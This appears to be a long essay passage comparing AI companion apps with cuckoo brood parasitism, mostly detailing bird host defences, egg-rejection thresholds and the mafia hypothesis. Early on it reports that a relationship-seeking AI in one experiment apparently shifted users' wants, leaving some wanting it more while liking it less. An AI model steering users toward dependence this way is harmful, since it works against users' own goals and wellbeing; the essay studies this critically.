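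Users' grief at losing a companion is hard to count only as a harm. People grieve for what they valued, so their grief is also evidence that the relationship gave them something. People also grieve when human friendships end, and that doesn't make the friendships parasitic. But a company can change or withdraw an AI companion without users' consent, and for all of them on the same day, so the benefit is less secure than it feels.

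### Whether the bond is really attachment

De Freitas takes this grief as evidence of separation distress, one of his four markers of attachment. But a 2026 review of 12 studies, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, finds that they fall short of showing either true attachment or behavioural addiction.

The disagreement is partly about how much evidence a claim of attachment needs. De Freitas finds behaviour that matches each of the four markers, but each kind of behaviour can have causes other than attachment.

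| Marker | Evidence that De Freitas cites | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity maintenance | Replika users talk to it daily and feel closer to it than to a close friend | Habit, and an app that is always within reach |
| Separation distress | Users mourn a companion after an update | Anger at losing a valued product |
| Safe haven | Loneliness falls after a chat | Any absorbing conversation may help |
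| Secure base | Students with a wellness app feel more connected to their university | Taking part in a supportive programme |

The comparison of mourning with disappointment makes the second row's alternative less convincing, so separation distress has the best support of the four. The safe-haven evidence is weaker than it looks because attachment theory predicts that a distressed person will seek out a particular figure, whereas the loneliness experiments assigned people to an unfamiliar chatbot and found that it comforted them. A better test would mildly upset long-term users and record whether they then chose their own companion, an equally capable new one or a friend.

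Attachment seems to depend on the product. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they were asked about. A claim that is true of Replika's devoted users may therefore not apply to most people who talk to an AI.

Addiction means losing control over a habit and continuing despite harm. Trials have found little evidence of it among new users. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's experiment, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Few of the students who had texted Sam continued once they no longer had to. Some people in Kirk's month-long experiment did come to want the AI more while liking it less, but that is far from enough to diagnose addiction.

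Neither label would settle whether users lose overall. De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can be good for people and wants to prevent only the dysfunctional kind. Users could be better off for a deep attachment to a companion, or lose an hour's sleep to it every night without being attached at all.

### Counting young birds and counting loneliness

Biologists can calculate a cuckoo's net effect on its crow hosts because they can measure both the harm and the benefit in surviving crows. The cuckoo takes food, which reduces the number of crows that survive, but it also protects them from predators, which increases that number. Canestrari and colleagues also checked that raising a cuckoo did not reduce the adult crows' survival or later breeding, since a reduction in either could have cancelled the gain.

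Studies of users have no such unit. They measure loneliness, mood, time, dependence and contact with other people, and these can move in opposite directions. If a companion lowers someone's loneliness score by 6 points every evening but leads them to see a friend once a month instead of twice, there is no formula for deciding whether they have gained overall. Two researchers who agree on all the data could still disagree about whether the app is a parasite if they weigh comfort and friendship differently.

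The number of children users have is the wrong measure of what they lose to companion AI, even though it would give a common unit for comparing them with cuckoo hosts. People who have fewer children because they are happy with an AI partner may have reduced their evolutionary fitness without being any worse off by their own standards. A user with a large family could still lose sleep, money and friends to an app. Users and reed warblers therefore suffer different kinds of loss, even if similar signals cause them.

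Brown and Brooks's complaint about phones suggests another standard, whether the product serves the user's own goals. Researchers could ask new users what they want from a companion, such as company after a bereavement or practice at talking to people, and check a year later whether they have it. This would allow for differences in what people want. But a companion may change what its users want, as the relationship-seeking AI in Kirk's experiment seems to have done. A user who first wanted more friends might by then say that the companion was enough, and researchers would have to decide which answer to believe.

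On the evidence so far, most users seem more like the crows than the reed warblers. A warbler that raises a common cuckoo loses its whole brood, and these trials found no loss on that scale. The average effects are small, though a minority of users could still be losing a great deal. The effects may also depend on the user's circumstances, as the cuckoo's effect on crows may depend on local predators.

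The difference in units also affects which defences can evolve. Natural selection favours a defence in birds only if the birds with it leave more surviving young. If an app deprives people of sleep or friendships but does not change how many children they raise, it puts no evolutionary pressure on them, however unhappy they become.

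## Which defences hosts evolve against cuckoos

Cuckoo hosts can attack the adult cuckoo near the nest, reject its egg, reject its chick, or stop feeding a chick that stays too long. *Uncovering Dangerous Cheats* points out that later defences bring less benefit than earlier ones.

### Attacking adult cuckoos

Many hosts mob cuckoos that come near the nest, and some aggressive species, such as the great reed warbler, can kill them. Other hosts sit on the nest so that the cuckoo cannot lay. Feeney and colleagues report that hosts in large colonies or cooperative groups are less likely to be parasitised, which suggests that living in larger groups helps protect nests.

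Attacking a brood parasite does not always stop it from laying. Mockingbirds attack shiny cowbirds during about 80% of laying visits, but the cowbirds endure the attacks until they have laid. The attacks can still limit how many of the mockingbirds' eggs the cowbirds destroy.

Hosts seem to learn to recognise adult parasites from a few features. For the common cuckoo, these include its yellow eye rings and the bars on its underside. *Cuckoo eyes are an important identification cue for the Oriental reed warbler* reports that the eyes are also a cue. Some hosts have an alarm call they use only for brood parasites, while others react to them as they would to any threat to the nest.

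Common cuckoos have several ways to avoid being mobbed by hosts. They watch nests from hidden perches, and they look like sparrowhawks, which eat small birds. A warbler may lose its brood if it mistakes a cuckoo for a hawk, but hesitating is still safer because mobbing a real hawk may get it killed. Female cuckoos also come in two colour forms, and hosts are less likely to mob the rarer one. The female's call can make hosts leave the nest, according to *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*.

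A host that sees a cuckoo but fails to stop it may still benefit, because some hosts then inspect their nests more closely and reject more cuckoo eggs.

### Rejecting eggs

A host can recognise a foreign egg by comparing it with an internal template of its own eggs or by picking out the odd one in the clutch. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, put three kinds of egg into nests at different stages of laying. The eggs that closely matched the host's own came from other Oriental reed warblers.

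| Added egg | Rejected before the host laid | Rejected with one host egg in the nest | Rejected with several host eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the host's | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |
| Poor match | 83.3% | 70% | 66.7% |
| Close match | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before laying, the warblers had no eggs of their own to compare with a foreign egg. They still rejected most of the poor matches and accepted all the close ones, so they must have had some template of what their own eggs look like.

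Great reed warblers seem to use both methods. They reject eggs that look unlike their own, even after researchers have replaced the whole clutch. But if most of the eggs in the nest are poor matches, they may reject the one that looks most like their own, because it is the odd one out.

Egg rejection varies widely between host species. Great reed warblers reject about a third of natural cuckoo eggs, according to *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*. Many Australian hosts accept eggs that look quite unlike their own. For such eggs, *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* lists rejection rates of 10.6% in superb fairy-wrens and 0% to 12.5% in three species of thornbill.

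Cuckoos can also lay eggs that are hard to see. Gerygones, small warblers of Australia and the Pacific, build domed nests with dark interiors. They accept the dark eggs of bronze-cuckoos but can throw out conspicuous model eggs, so accepting a cuckoo's egg does not show that a host is unable to reject eggs. The zoologist Tomáš Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, suggests that dark eggs may have evolved because hosts removed eggs they could see.

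Some hosts abandon the whole nest, which doesn't require them to identify the foreign egg. Grey bushchats in China often do this if a cuckoo lays early in their laying period, but not if it lays late. Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Nest desertion as an anti-parasitism strategy in hosts*, argue that this has favoured cuckoos that lay late, even though laying early would give their chicks a head start.

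### Why hosts that reject eggs accept chicks

Most hosts that reject cuckoo eggs go on feeding cuckoo chicks, even though a bird that can spot a slightly odd egg should easily notice how much larger the chick is than its own. At about two weeks old, a common cuckoo chick weighs around 50 grams, while a reed warbler chick about to leave the nest weighs less than 10.

Oriental reed warblers can still recognise foreign eggs after their chicks hatch. *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage* reports that they rejected 14 of 17 model eggs in neighbouring nests while feeding chicks, much as they had during incubation.

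In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem proposed that learning to recognise eggs is safe but learning to recognise chicks is not. His argument runs as follows:

1. A young bird learns what its eggs and chicks look like from its first nest.
2. If a cuckoo lays in that nest, most of the eggs are still the bird's own. The bird may learn to accept the cuckoo's type of egg as well, but it will not reject its own.
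3. Once the cuckoo hatches, it throws everything else out. A bird whose first brood is a cuckoo therefore learns only the cuckoo's appearance.
4. In every later nest, that bird rejects its own chicks as foreign.

A hypothetical example shows how harmful this mistake is. Suppose 100 birds nest four times each and a fifth of the nests contain a cuckoo chick. If the birds accept every chick, they raise 320 broods of their own.

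Now suppose that the birds learn from their first brood. Twenty of them learn the cuckoo's appearance and never raise any young. The other 80 raise their first brood and reject any cuckoo chick after that. If rejecting a cuckoo saves enough time to raise half a brood on average, these birds raise 0.9 broods from each of their three later nests, or 3.7 in all. Together they raise 296 broods, fewer than the 320 raised by birds that accept everything. Even if each rejection saved a full brood, the learners would only equal that total. Under these assumptions, they would never raise more broods than birds that accept everything, whatever the rate of parasitism.

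Grim objects that Lotem's model depends on learning, as Lotem recognised. In many host species, first-year birds already reject foreign eggs, and most studies have found that a female's age does not affect whether she rejects them. Some species reject nearly all foreign eggs, so they cannot have many inexperienced birds that accept them. But great reed warblers do fit Lotem's assumption, since inexperienced birds accept foreign eggs and older ones are better at telling them from their own. These findings are about eggs, and researchers have little evidence on how birds come to recognise chicks.

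Large-billed gerygones avoid the trap because their template for recognising chicks seems to be largely inborn. Noh, Gloag and Langmore found in *True recognition of nestlings by hosts selects for mimetic cuckoo chicks* that the birds use the number of down feathers to tell whether a newly hatched chick is their own. Lotem's model can therefore explain why hosts don't learn to recognise chicks from their first brood, but not why inborn recognition is so uncommon.

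### How one defence can block another

A host that is good at rejecting eggs rarely meets a cuckoo chick. Grim calls this the "rarer enemy" effect, because the host's own behaviour makes the parasite's chick even rarer than its egg. Strategy-blocking is the broader idea that an early defence can work so well that it removes selection for a later one.

In New Caledonia, researchers found cuckoo eggs in 16% of the gerygone nests they studied, equivalent to 160 in every 1,000. If hosts rejected 90% of these eggs, at most 16 of every 1,000 nests would go on to have a cuckoo chick. If they rejected only 10%, as superb fairy-wrens do with odd eggs, up to 144 would, and the ability to reject chicks would be useful nine times as often.

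Rejecting a common cuckoo's egg can save the brood, but by the time most hosts could react to the chick, it has thrown their young out. Rejecting the chick then only spares the hosts the remaining work of raising it and perhaps leaves them enough of the season to nest again.

Grim (2006) predicted that chick rejection should evolve mainly in hosts that have to accept parasites' eggs because the eggs match their own. The broad geographical pattern fits this prediction. Science in Poland explains that many hosts in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas reject eggs but accept chicks. Hosts of the shining bronze-cuckoo, however, leave its eggs in the nest, and some of them reject its chicks.

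Strategy-blocking does not explain every case. Great reed warblers reject only about a third of natural cuckoo eggs, which should leave many cuckoo chicks to hatch in their nests and select for a second defence. The grey gerygone of New Zealand rejects neither eggs nor chicks, so weak egg rejection does not guarantee that a later defence will evolve. Several of the known chick rejecters are closely related gerygones, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated species would be.

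One defence can also help another to evolve, which Rebecca Kilner and Naomi Langmore call strategy-facilitation. In a 2011 review of brood parasites in birds and insects, they proposed that hosts differ in how many defences they have because facilitation outweighs blocking in some species but not in others. Thorogood, Gloag and colleagues (2019), in *The coevolutionary biology of brood parasitism*, cite this as an example of what can be learned by comparing birds with insects. Large-billed gerygones are a possible example of facilitation, because seeing an adult cuckoo at the nest during laying affects how they later treat chicks.

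### Hosts that reject chicks

Superb fairy-wrens were the first well-studied exception. In 2003, Langmore, Sarah Hunt and Kilner reported that the wrens abandoned about 40% of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks within days of hatching and left them to starve. The wrens also abandoned all of the few chicks of the shining bronze-cuckoo, a species that seldom uses them as hosts.

The wrens respond both to a chick's begging call and to its being alone in the nest. The mother calls to her eggs before they hatch, and her chicks later include part of that call in their begging, which may help her recognise them. By the time a wren abandons a cuckoo, its own brood is already dead, so it gains only the chance to breed again sooner. The cuckoo chick counters this defence by matching the begging call of the wren's own chicks.

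Gerygones can remove a cuckoo chick before they lose their own young. In 2010 two research groups filmed parents in Australia picking up live little bronze-cuckoo chicks in their bills and throwing them out of the nest. Nobody had seen a host do this before. One group also recorded parents throwing out their own chicks by mistake.

The clearest figures come from the fan-tailed gerygone of New Caledonia. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* (Attisano, Sato and colleagues, 2018) reports on 190 active nests over six breeding seasons, and 30 of these nests contained cuckoo eggs. The gerygones accepted every cuckoo egg but threw out all 15 cuckoo chicks that hatched, within 24 hours, and none of their own. The researchers had hatched four of the 15 artificially and placed them in the nests.

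Attisano and colleagues estimate that fewer than 3% of cuckoos succeed at their sites, but 15 chicks are too few to support such a precise figure. Even if almost one chick in five survived, 15 rejections in a row would not be very surprising. The researchers also saw four successful cuckoos at other sites. Still, the hosts clearly respond differently to eggs and chicks, and the pattern is the reverse of that in Europe.

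It is less clear how these gerygones recognise the cuckoo. Their own chicks can be dark or bright, sometimes in the same nest, and the two types differ more in skin colour from each other than either does from the cuckoo chick. The parents sometimes throw out the cuckoo before their own eggs hatch, so they don't need to compare it with their young. Chicks this young do not yet have well-formed begging calls. Attisano and colleagues suggest that the parents combine several cues, possibly including smell.

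Hosts' rejection of cuckoo chicks has led bronze-cuckoos to evolve chicks that look like the hosts' own young. Mongabay's *Masters of deception* (2024) describes a study that found that coevolution between cuckoos and their hosts drives the formation of new species.

Chick rejection may be more common than it seems. In *Equal rights for chick brood parasites*, Grim (2007) argued that research and textbooks have given the impression that hosts can defend themselves only at the egg stage. A missing egg is easy to notice, but researchers may not notice if a host rejects a chick gradually by feeding it less or bringing poorer food. Many studies also stopped before the chicks left the nest, so they could have missed late desertions. Hosts may accept a cuckoo chick that closely resembles their own young, even though they would reject a less similar one. However, some cuckoo chicks do badly for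 reasons unrelated to host defence.

### Limiting care without recognition

Hosts can also defend themselves without telling a cuckoo chick from their own. Young reed warblers leave the nest after 11 or 12 days, while a cuckoo raised by reed warblers usually stays for about 18. Parents that stopped feeding any chick after about 13 days would starve the cuckoo without losing any of their own.

Grim (2006), in *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host*, tested whether reed warblers in the Czech Republic discriminate against cuckoo chicks without recognising them. Over five breeding seasons, he swapped warbler broods that differed in age by about five days. Parents given younger chicks had to care for them longer than usual, while those given older chicks could stop sooner. He used broods of one and four chicks to separate the effect of the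 length of care from that of the amount of work.

| Nests | Deserted |
|---|---|
| Shortened care | 0 of 30 |
| Normal care | 0 of 48 |
| Prolonged care, one chick | 3 of 14 |
| Prolonged care, four chicks | 3 of 13 |
| Natural nests with a cuckoo chick | 9 of 57 |

The parents stayed near the deserted nests but stopped feeding the chicks. The length of care is the best explanation. Exhaustion is unlikely, because a single warbler chick needs less than half as much food as a normal brood, yet parents deserted single chicks about as often as broods of four. A dislike of single chicks is also unlikely, because no parents deserted a single chick when care lasted the normal time. The experiment had only six desertions, so workload could still have some effect.

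The warblers deserted chicks of their own species after about 12 days and cuckoo chicks after about 14 and a half. Grim suggests that the cuckoo's begging may delay desertion, or that its larger reserves may keep it alive longer after feeding stops. Deserting at this age still saves the warblers up to a month of care.

Cuckoos have no obvious way around this defence. A chick cannot leave a reed warbler's nest before it is about 16 days old, because its feet are too weak to grip the reeds. It already grows as fast as the warblers' feeding allows, so it cannot shorten its stay by growing faster. Looking more like a warbler chick would not help either, because the parents respond to how long the chick stays.

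*A recognition-free mechanism for reliable rejection of brood parasites* (2007) argues that parents can reliably reject parasites by abandoning broods that stay longer than their own young would. The reed warblers did not do this reliably. They deserted only 16% of cuckoo chicks and kept caring for 21 of the 27 broods that needed prolonged care. Grim thinks that cuckoos may have begun using this population only recently, which would have given the defence little time to spread.

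The limit may not have evolved as a defence against cuckoos. Grim suggests that hormones could control it. In pied flycatchers, for example, prolactin stays high for 16 or 17 days after incubation begins, then falls sharply in females even if experimenters have delayed hatching and the eggs still need warmth. A hormonal limit like this would stop parents from caring for any brood indefinitely, and rejecting cuckoos would be a side effect.

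A defence that requires no recognition could also suit people who know that a companion is a program and still feel responsible for it. They could decide in advance when to stop talking, without judging whether its distress is real. The warblers' time limit works because their own young always leave the nest before a cuckoo could. Human relationships have no fixed length, so a user would have to choose a limit, and it might end conversations that do them good.

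### How the contest ends for hosts

Kilner and Langmore's review identified four common outcomes for hosts:

- **Resistance:** The host's defences work well enough to defeat most attempts at parasitism.
- **Several lines of defence:** The host can act at more than one stage, for example by attacking adult cuckoos and rejecting eggs.
- **Acceptance:** The host raises the parasite without putting up an effective defence.
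- **Tolerance:** The host still raises the parasite but has adaptations that reduce the damage, such as laying more eggs so that some of its own young survive.

Hosts can tolerate a parasite within a single nest only if some of their own young survive alongside it, as young crows can with a great spotted cuckoo. Kilner and Langmore describe tolerance as an outcome that parasites impose on hosts, whereas the other three outcomes depend more on the host's characteristics.

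Researchers have found that hosts tend to lose when the parasite avoids detection, either by slipping into the nest unnoticed or by laying eggs that are hard to see. Hosts have a better chance when the contest depends on physical strength, or when the parasite has to copy their eggs and the hosts can evolve more distinctive ones. Gerygones lose to the bronze-cuckoo at the egg stage because its dark eggs are hard to see, but in New Caledonia they usually win once the chick has hatched.

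## What a defence costs and when it pays

A defence that works can still leave a host worse off. A bird that throws out cuckoo eggs will sometimes throw out its own, and where cuckoos are rare it can lose more young to these mistakes than it would to cuckoos. Davies and his colleagues Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik calculated in 1996 how common cuckoos have to be before reed warblers benefit from rejecting eggs.

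### Accepting or rejecting a suspect egg

The calculation counts a warbler's own eggs that are left in a nest where they can survive. Davies gives the source of each number. An average clutch has four eggs, of which three remain after a cuckoo has laid.

A warbler that accepts every egg keeps all four of its own eggs if no cuckoo has laid in its nest, but loses them all if one has.

A warbler that tries to reject a closely matching cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg in 30% of cases. The cuckoo then hatches and the warbler again ends up with none. In the other 70%, it removes the right egg but cracks an average of half an egg of its own, so it keeps 2.5 of the three. Across both outcomes, it keeps an average of 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.75 eggs.

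The same warbler can also make mistakes when there is no cuckoo egg, and Davies and his colleagues assumed that it does so in 30% of these cases too. When it makes a mistake, it throws out an average of 1.2 of its own four eggs and keeps 2.8. Across all cases without a cuckoo egg, it keeps an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 3.64 eggs, which Davies rounds to 3.6.

| | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
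|---|---|---|
| Accept | 4 | 0 |
| Reject | 3.6 | 1.75 |

Rejecting therefore gains 1.75 eggs if there is a cuckoo egg (call this B, the benefit) and loses 0.4 if there is not (C, the cost). If a share p of nests contains a cuckoo egg, rejecting breaks even when B × p = C × (1 − p). Solving for p gives the critical parasitism frequency, the share of parasitised nests above which rejecting suspect eggs pays better than accepting them:

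p* = C / (B + C) = 0.4 / (1.75 + 0.4) = 0.19, or 19%

Without the rounding, C is 0.36 and the threshold is 17%. The calculations below use the unrounded figure.

The threshold is well below half because a warbler loses its whole brood to a cuckoo, but less than half an egg on average to needless suspicion. Even so, a warbler has little time to make up for a mistake. Davies says in a University of Cambridge article that most reed warblers have only one or two summers to breed.

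Davies compared the threshold with measured rates of parasitism. The table adds the average number of eggs each kind of warbler would keep at those rates.

| Place and year | Parasitised nests | Eggs kept by accepting | Eggs kept by rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain as a whole | 6% | 3.76 | 3.53 |
| Fenland study sites, 1986 | 9% | 3.64 | 3.47 |
| Fenland study sites, 1985 | 22% | 3.12 | 3.22 |

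Accepting is better in two of the three rows, and rejecting gains only a tenth of an egg in the third. The warblers did mostly accept closely matching eggs, including 97% of model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs.

When the researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, the warblers rejected the model egg in 56% of cases. Cuckoos sometimes visit a nest only to inspect it. If seeing one always meant that it had laid, the warblers should have rejected every time. Nobody knows how high a risk they infer from the sight of a cuckoo, so the experiment supports the idea that rejection depends on risk but doesn't confirm the exact threshold.

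### How often birds make mistakes

The threshold is sensitive to recognition errors, in which a host rejects its own egg instead of the parasite's, or rejects one when the nest has no parasite egg. As these errors become more common, hosts that reject eggs lose more of their own and remove fewer of the parasite's.

| Errors assumed | C | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of cases | 0.18 | 2.13 | 8% |
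| 30% of cases, as in the original | 0.36 | 1.75 | 17% |
| 60% of cases | 0.72 | 1.00 | 42% |
| 30% with a cuckoo egg, 7% without | 0.08 | 1.75 | 5% |

A host's own eggs vary a little, and a cuckoo's egg usually differs from them more, but the two ranges can overlap, so a host cannot avoid errors just by being more careful. *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) describes this problem using signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on unreliable evidence. A host that rejects even slightly unusual eggs will catch more cuckoo eggs, including good matches, but will also lose more of its own. Reed warblers at Davies's site rejected eggs unlike their own at 69% of nests, far more often than they rejected close matches.

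The weakest number in the calculation is the error rate in nests without a cuckoo egg, because Davies and his colleagues assumed it. In *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts*, Stokke, Røskaft and colleagues looked for such errors in eight populations of seven European species. They marked the eggs and checked the nests daily. A single egg vanished from about 7% of reed warbler and great reed warbler nests and from less than 1% of the other species' nests.

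If reed warblers made errors in only 7% of nests without a cuckoo egg, the threshold would fall to about 5%, as in the last row of the table. Rejecting would then be better than accepting at the average British rate of parasitism, which would reverse the original conclusion.

But missing eggs are an uncertain measure of how often warblers reject their own eggs by mistake. In one study, cuckoos took eggs from 12% of reed warbler nests without laying in them, so warblers may not have caused all the losses. On the other hand, only birds that reject eggs can make this mistake. If half the birds accept every egg, the error rate among the other half must be twice the average for all birds.

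Stokke and colleagues estimated that rejection becomes worthwhile for reed warblers in Spain when cuckoos parasitise between 2.9% and 23.3% of nests, with the threshold depending on how many birds they assumed could reject. Cuckoos parasitised only 2% of nests there, so rejection was not worthwhile under any of these assumptions. In the other seven populations, parasitism was at or above the threshold. For chaffinches and bramblings the threshold was zero, so even rare parasitism would make rejection worthwhile.

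Stokke and colleagues conclude that errors are too rare to hold back egg rejection in most hosts. But most of the species they studied already reject odd eggs strongly, and such species tend to lay uniform clutches, which make a foreign egg easy to spot. A host that accepts foreign eggs might make more mistakes if it began to reject them. The results are therefore better evidence of why existing defences persist than of why some hosts lack them.

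*Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* (Lindholm, 1999) uses a smaller benefit, B, which makes the condition stricter. In that model, even a warbler inclined to reject removes a closely matching cuckoo egg only 19% of the time, and then keeps 2.7 eggs, so B is about 0.5 instead of 1.75. If cuckoos parasitise 1% of nests, rejecting is worthwhile only if a warbler throws out one of its own eggs in fewer than about one in 190 unparasitised nests.

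Lindholm also found that some warblers recognise an egg as foreign and keep it anyway. At Llangorse Lake in Wales, where cuckoos do not parasitise the reed warblers, some birds pecked hard at a solid model egg, in extreme cases up to 100 times in half an hour. Birds that pecked the egg were no more likely to reject it than to accept it. When Lindholm painted one of the warblers' own eggs brown, which made it look foreign but left it easy to break, they rejected it more often. A bird that keeps a foreign egg may therefore have recognised it but not put enough effort into removing it.

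### The cost of attacks and alarm calls

The formula also applies to attacking an adult cuckoo, which a host may confuse with a hawk. Here p is the chance that the approaching bird is a cuckoo, B is the gain from driving a cuckoo away, and C is the average loss from attacking a hawk. If C were twice B, a host would gain on average by attacking only if the chance of a cuckoo was above two in three.

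Reed warblers reduce this risk by treating cuckoos and hawks differently. Davies cites experiments in which the warblers attacked cuckoos near the nest but mobbed hawks from a safe distance. They also stop attacking cuckoos once their own young have left the nest, when cuckoos no longer threaten them.

Alarm calls carry a different risk, because a cuckoo can use them to find the nest. Marton, Fülöp and colleagues (2019), in *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention*, studied great reed warblers, which nest in dense reeds. Only one of 16 nests was visible to a drone camera, so cuckoos probably struggle to find them by sight alone. The researchers then played cuckoos recordings of the warblers' alarm calls and, for comparison, the calls of collared doves. Five of 16 female cuckoos approached the loudspeaker during the alarm calls and none during the dove calls. Among males, seven of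 16 approached during the alarm calls and one during the dove calls.

Warblers that gave alarm calls when researchers visited were more likely to have a cuckoo egg in their nest. The calls may have led cuckoos to the nests, but Marton and colleagues note that an earlier visit from a cuckoo might instead have made those warblers more vigilant. The playback experiment avoids this problem and shows that the calls attract cuckoos, but it doesn't measure how many more eggs cuckoos lay as a result.

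A defence against one enemy can also interfere with a defence against another. The green-backed tit, a Chinese bird that nests in holes, covers its eggs with nest material while it is still laying, probably to hide them from predators. Ye and Yang (2026), in *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit*, put a white foreign egg into each of 16 nests during laying. The tits accepted every one until the clutch was complete. Once they had uncovered the eggs to incubate them, they rejected 94%. Covering the eggs probably keeps the tits from seeing the foreign one, so they are temporarily vulnerable to parasitism despite being good at recognising eggs.

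### Parasites that punish rejection

A parasite can punish hosts that reject its eggs by destroying their nests. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis. In a 1995 study, Manuel Soler and his colleagues removed great spotted cuckoo eggs from magpie nests. When they returned, they found more than half of the nests completely destroyed, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World*. Ruiz-Raya and Soler report that magpies accept more cuckoo eggs after such an attack.

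*Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance* (2007) reports the most controlled test, which involved brown-headed cowbirds and prothonotary warblers in Illinois. Hoover and Robinson used nest boxes that other predators could not reach, removed cowbird eggs from some of them, and controlled whether cowbirds could get in.

| Treatment of the nest | Nests | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
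| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds could return | 46 | 56% |
| No cowbird egg, cowbirds could enter | 72 | 20% |
| Cowbird egg left, cowbirds could return | 32 | 6% |
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds then shut out | 16 | 0% |
| Cowbirds never able to enter | 16 | 0% |

The fourth row is strong evidence that cowbirds were responsible. If the warblers had abandoned or damaged their own clutches after losing an egg, they should have done so in these nests too. Cowbirds also seem to destroy some nests they have not laid in, which forces the owners to nest again and gives the cowbirds another chance to lay. Of 20 warblers that nested again after a suspected attack, 85% received a cowbird egg, compared with 36% of other nests in the same period.

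Nests from which the researchers had removed a cowbird egg produced 60% fewer young warblers than nests that kept one. In the formula, punishment had made B negative. Rejection then leaves the host worse off whether or not there is a parasite's egg, so it isn't worthwhile at any rate of parasitism. But Hoover and Robinson followed only one nesting attempt for each pair, so the loss over a whole season could be smaller.

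The Max Planck Society's *Fear of the cuckoo mafia* describes a model in which punishment works only if hosts can learn and parasites return to the same nests. Accepting the parasite's egg must also leave the host with some young. A reed warbler that accepts a common cuckoo's egg loses its whole brood anyway, so Davies doubts that the threat of punishment could make it comply.

Cowbirds do not punish all their hosts either. *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (Turner, Hauber and Reichard, 2022) used records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia. Juncos were more likely to raise young in the 116 nests from which researchers had removed a cowbird egg than in the 46 where it remained. Only five of those 46 nests produced a young junco, so juncos would have gained little by accepting the egg to avoid punishment. The researchers did not remove the eggs as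 part of a planned experiment, but if punishment were widespread, juncos should have done worse in the nests without the egg.

### Evolutionary lag or equilibrium

A host may lack a defence that would benefit it because the defence has not had time to evolve, which biologists call evolutionary lag. Or the defence may be missing because it would do the host more harm than good, which they call evolutionary equilibrium. Dunnocks show why the two explanations are hard to tell apart. They lay plain turquoise eggs but accept the cuckoo's pale, speckled ones, although cuckoos in Britain parasitise them about as often as hosts that reject cuckoo eggs. The eggs look so different that dunnocks should rarely reject their own by mistake, which points to lag, but rejecting eggs could harm them in some other way that nobody has measured.

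The best evidence for lag comes from brown-headed cowbirds, which have spread across North America over the past two centuries as people cleared forests for farming. Grassland and scrub birds are old hosts, but many forest birds encountered cowbirds only recently. Davies describes a comparison by Hosoi and Rothstein that found stronger rejection among old hosts, even after accounting for how many young each species loses to a cowbird.

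Among the old hosts, species that lose more young also reject more, but Hosoi and Rothstein found no such relationship among the new hosts. Lag predicts this difference, because only the old hosts have had time to evolve defences that match their losses. Equilibrium alone does not explain why a species' history should matter after accounting for its present losses, although forest and grassland birds may differ in other ways that affect how much rejecting harms them.

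The Virginia juncos may be another case of lag. Cowbirds reached the area only in the 1960s, and the juncos accept their eggs even though nests do better when researchers remove them. But the researchers always removed the right egg. A junco would probably make mistakes, because its eggs look similar to cowbird eggs.

The equilibrium explanation has good theoretical support. In a model by Fugo Takasu and colleagues, hosts that reject cuckoo eggs become more common while parasitism is high. The cuckoo population then falls, and parasitism may become too rare for rejection to benefit hosts. Rejection stops spreading, and the host population can remain a mixture of accepters and rejecters.

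Field studies have also found costs high enough to make acceptance the better choice for some hosts. Small-billed cowbird hosts struggle to remove the parasite's thick-shelled egg, so they must accept it or abandon the nest. Abandoning can be worse if nest sites are scarce and some of the host's own young would survive beside the cowbird. In Australia, the breeding season is long enough for splendid fairy-wrens that lose a brood to a cuckoo to raise another and catch up with pairs that escaped. This reduces the benefit of rejecting the egg, but Davies points out that it doesn't explain why the wrens don't reject it anyway and save themselves the work of raising a cuckoo.

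Lag and equilibrium can both explain the broad pattern Davies found when comparing experiments in which researchers added eggs unlike the hosts' own to nests. Of 51 cowbird hosts, 27 accepted most of the eggs, compared with 15 of 58 cuckoo hosts. Five of the cowbird hosts rejected at intermediate rates, compared with 17 of the cuckoo hosts. The lag explanation is that many cowbird hosts are new and have not begun to reject, and that heavy parasitism makes rejection spread quickly once it appears. The equilibrium explanation is that rejection by some hosts reduces the number of cowbirds, so the remaining hosts no longer gain from rejecting.

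Prothonotary warblers show how a hidden cost of rejection can look like evolutionary lag. *Experiments and observations of prothonotary warblers* reported that the birds seldom deserted nests parasitised during laying, and suggested lag as an explanation. Hoover and Robinson's experiment then showed that rejecting could bring an attack. A calculation that a host would do better to reject can therefore be wrong if it leaves out a cost.

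Davies concludes that both evolutionary lag and equilibrium probably occur in nature. Stokke and colleagues still consider lag the most plausible explanation for most cowbird hosts, while reed warblers that accept well-matched eggs are among the better candidates for equilibrium.

If a host lacks a defence because of evolutionary lag, it would benefit from rejecting suspect eggs now, even with its present rate of mistakes, and the defence should spread if the host has the necessary genetic variation. If it lacks one because it is at equilibrium, becoming more suspicious would make it worse off. Its losses may still be heavy, since a population with cuckoos in 9% of its nests loses 9% of its broods.

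Such a host could gain from telling the eggs apart more accurately. On the reed warbler figures, accepting is better at 9% parasitism if birds make errors in 30% of cases. If they made half as many errors, rejecting would be better above 8% parasitism, and so slightly better at 9%. The same distinction between suspicion and accuracy applies to people judging whether a companion's plea deserves an answer.

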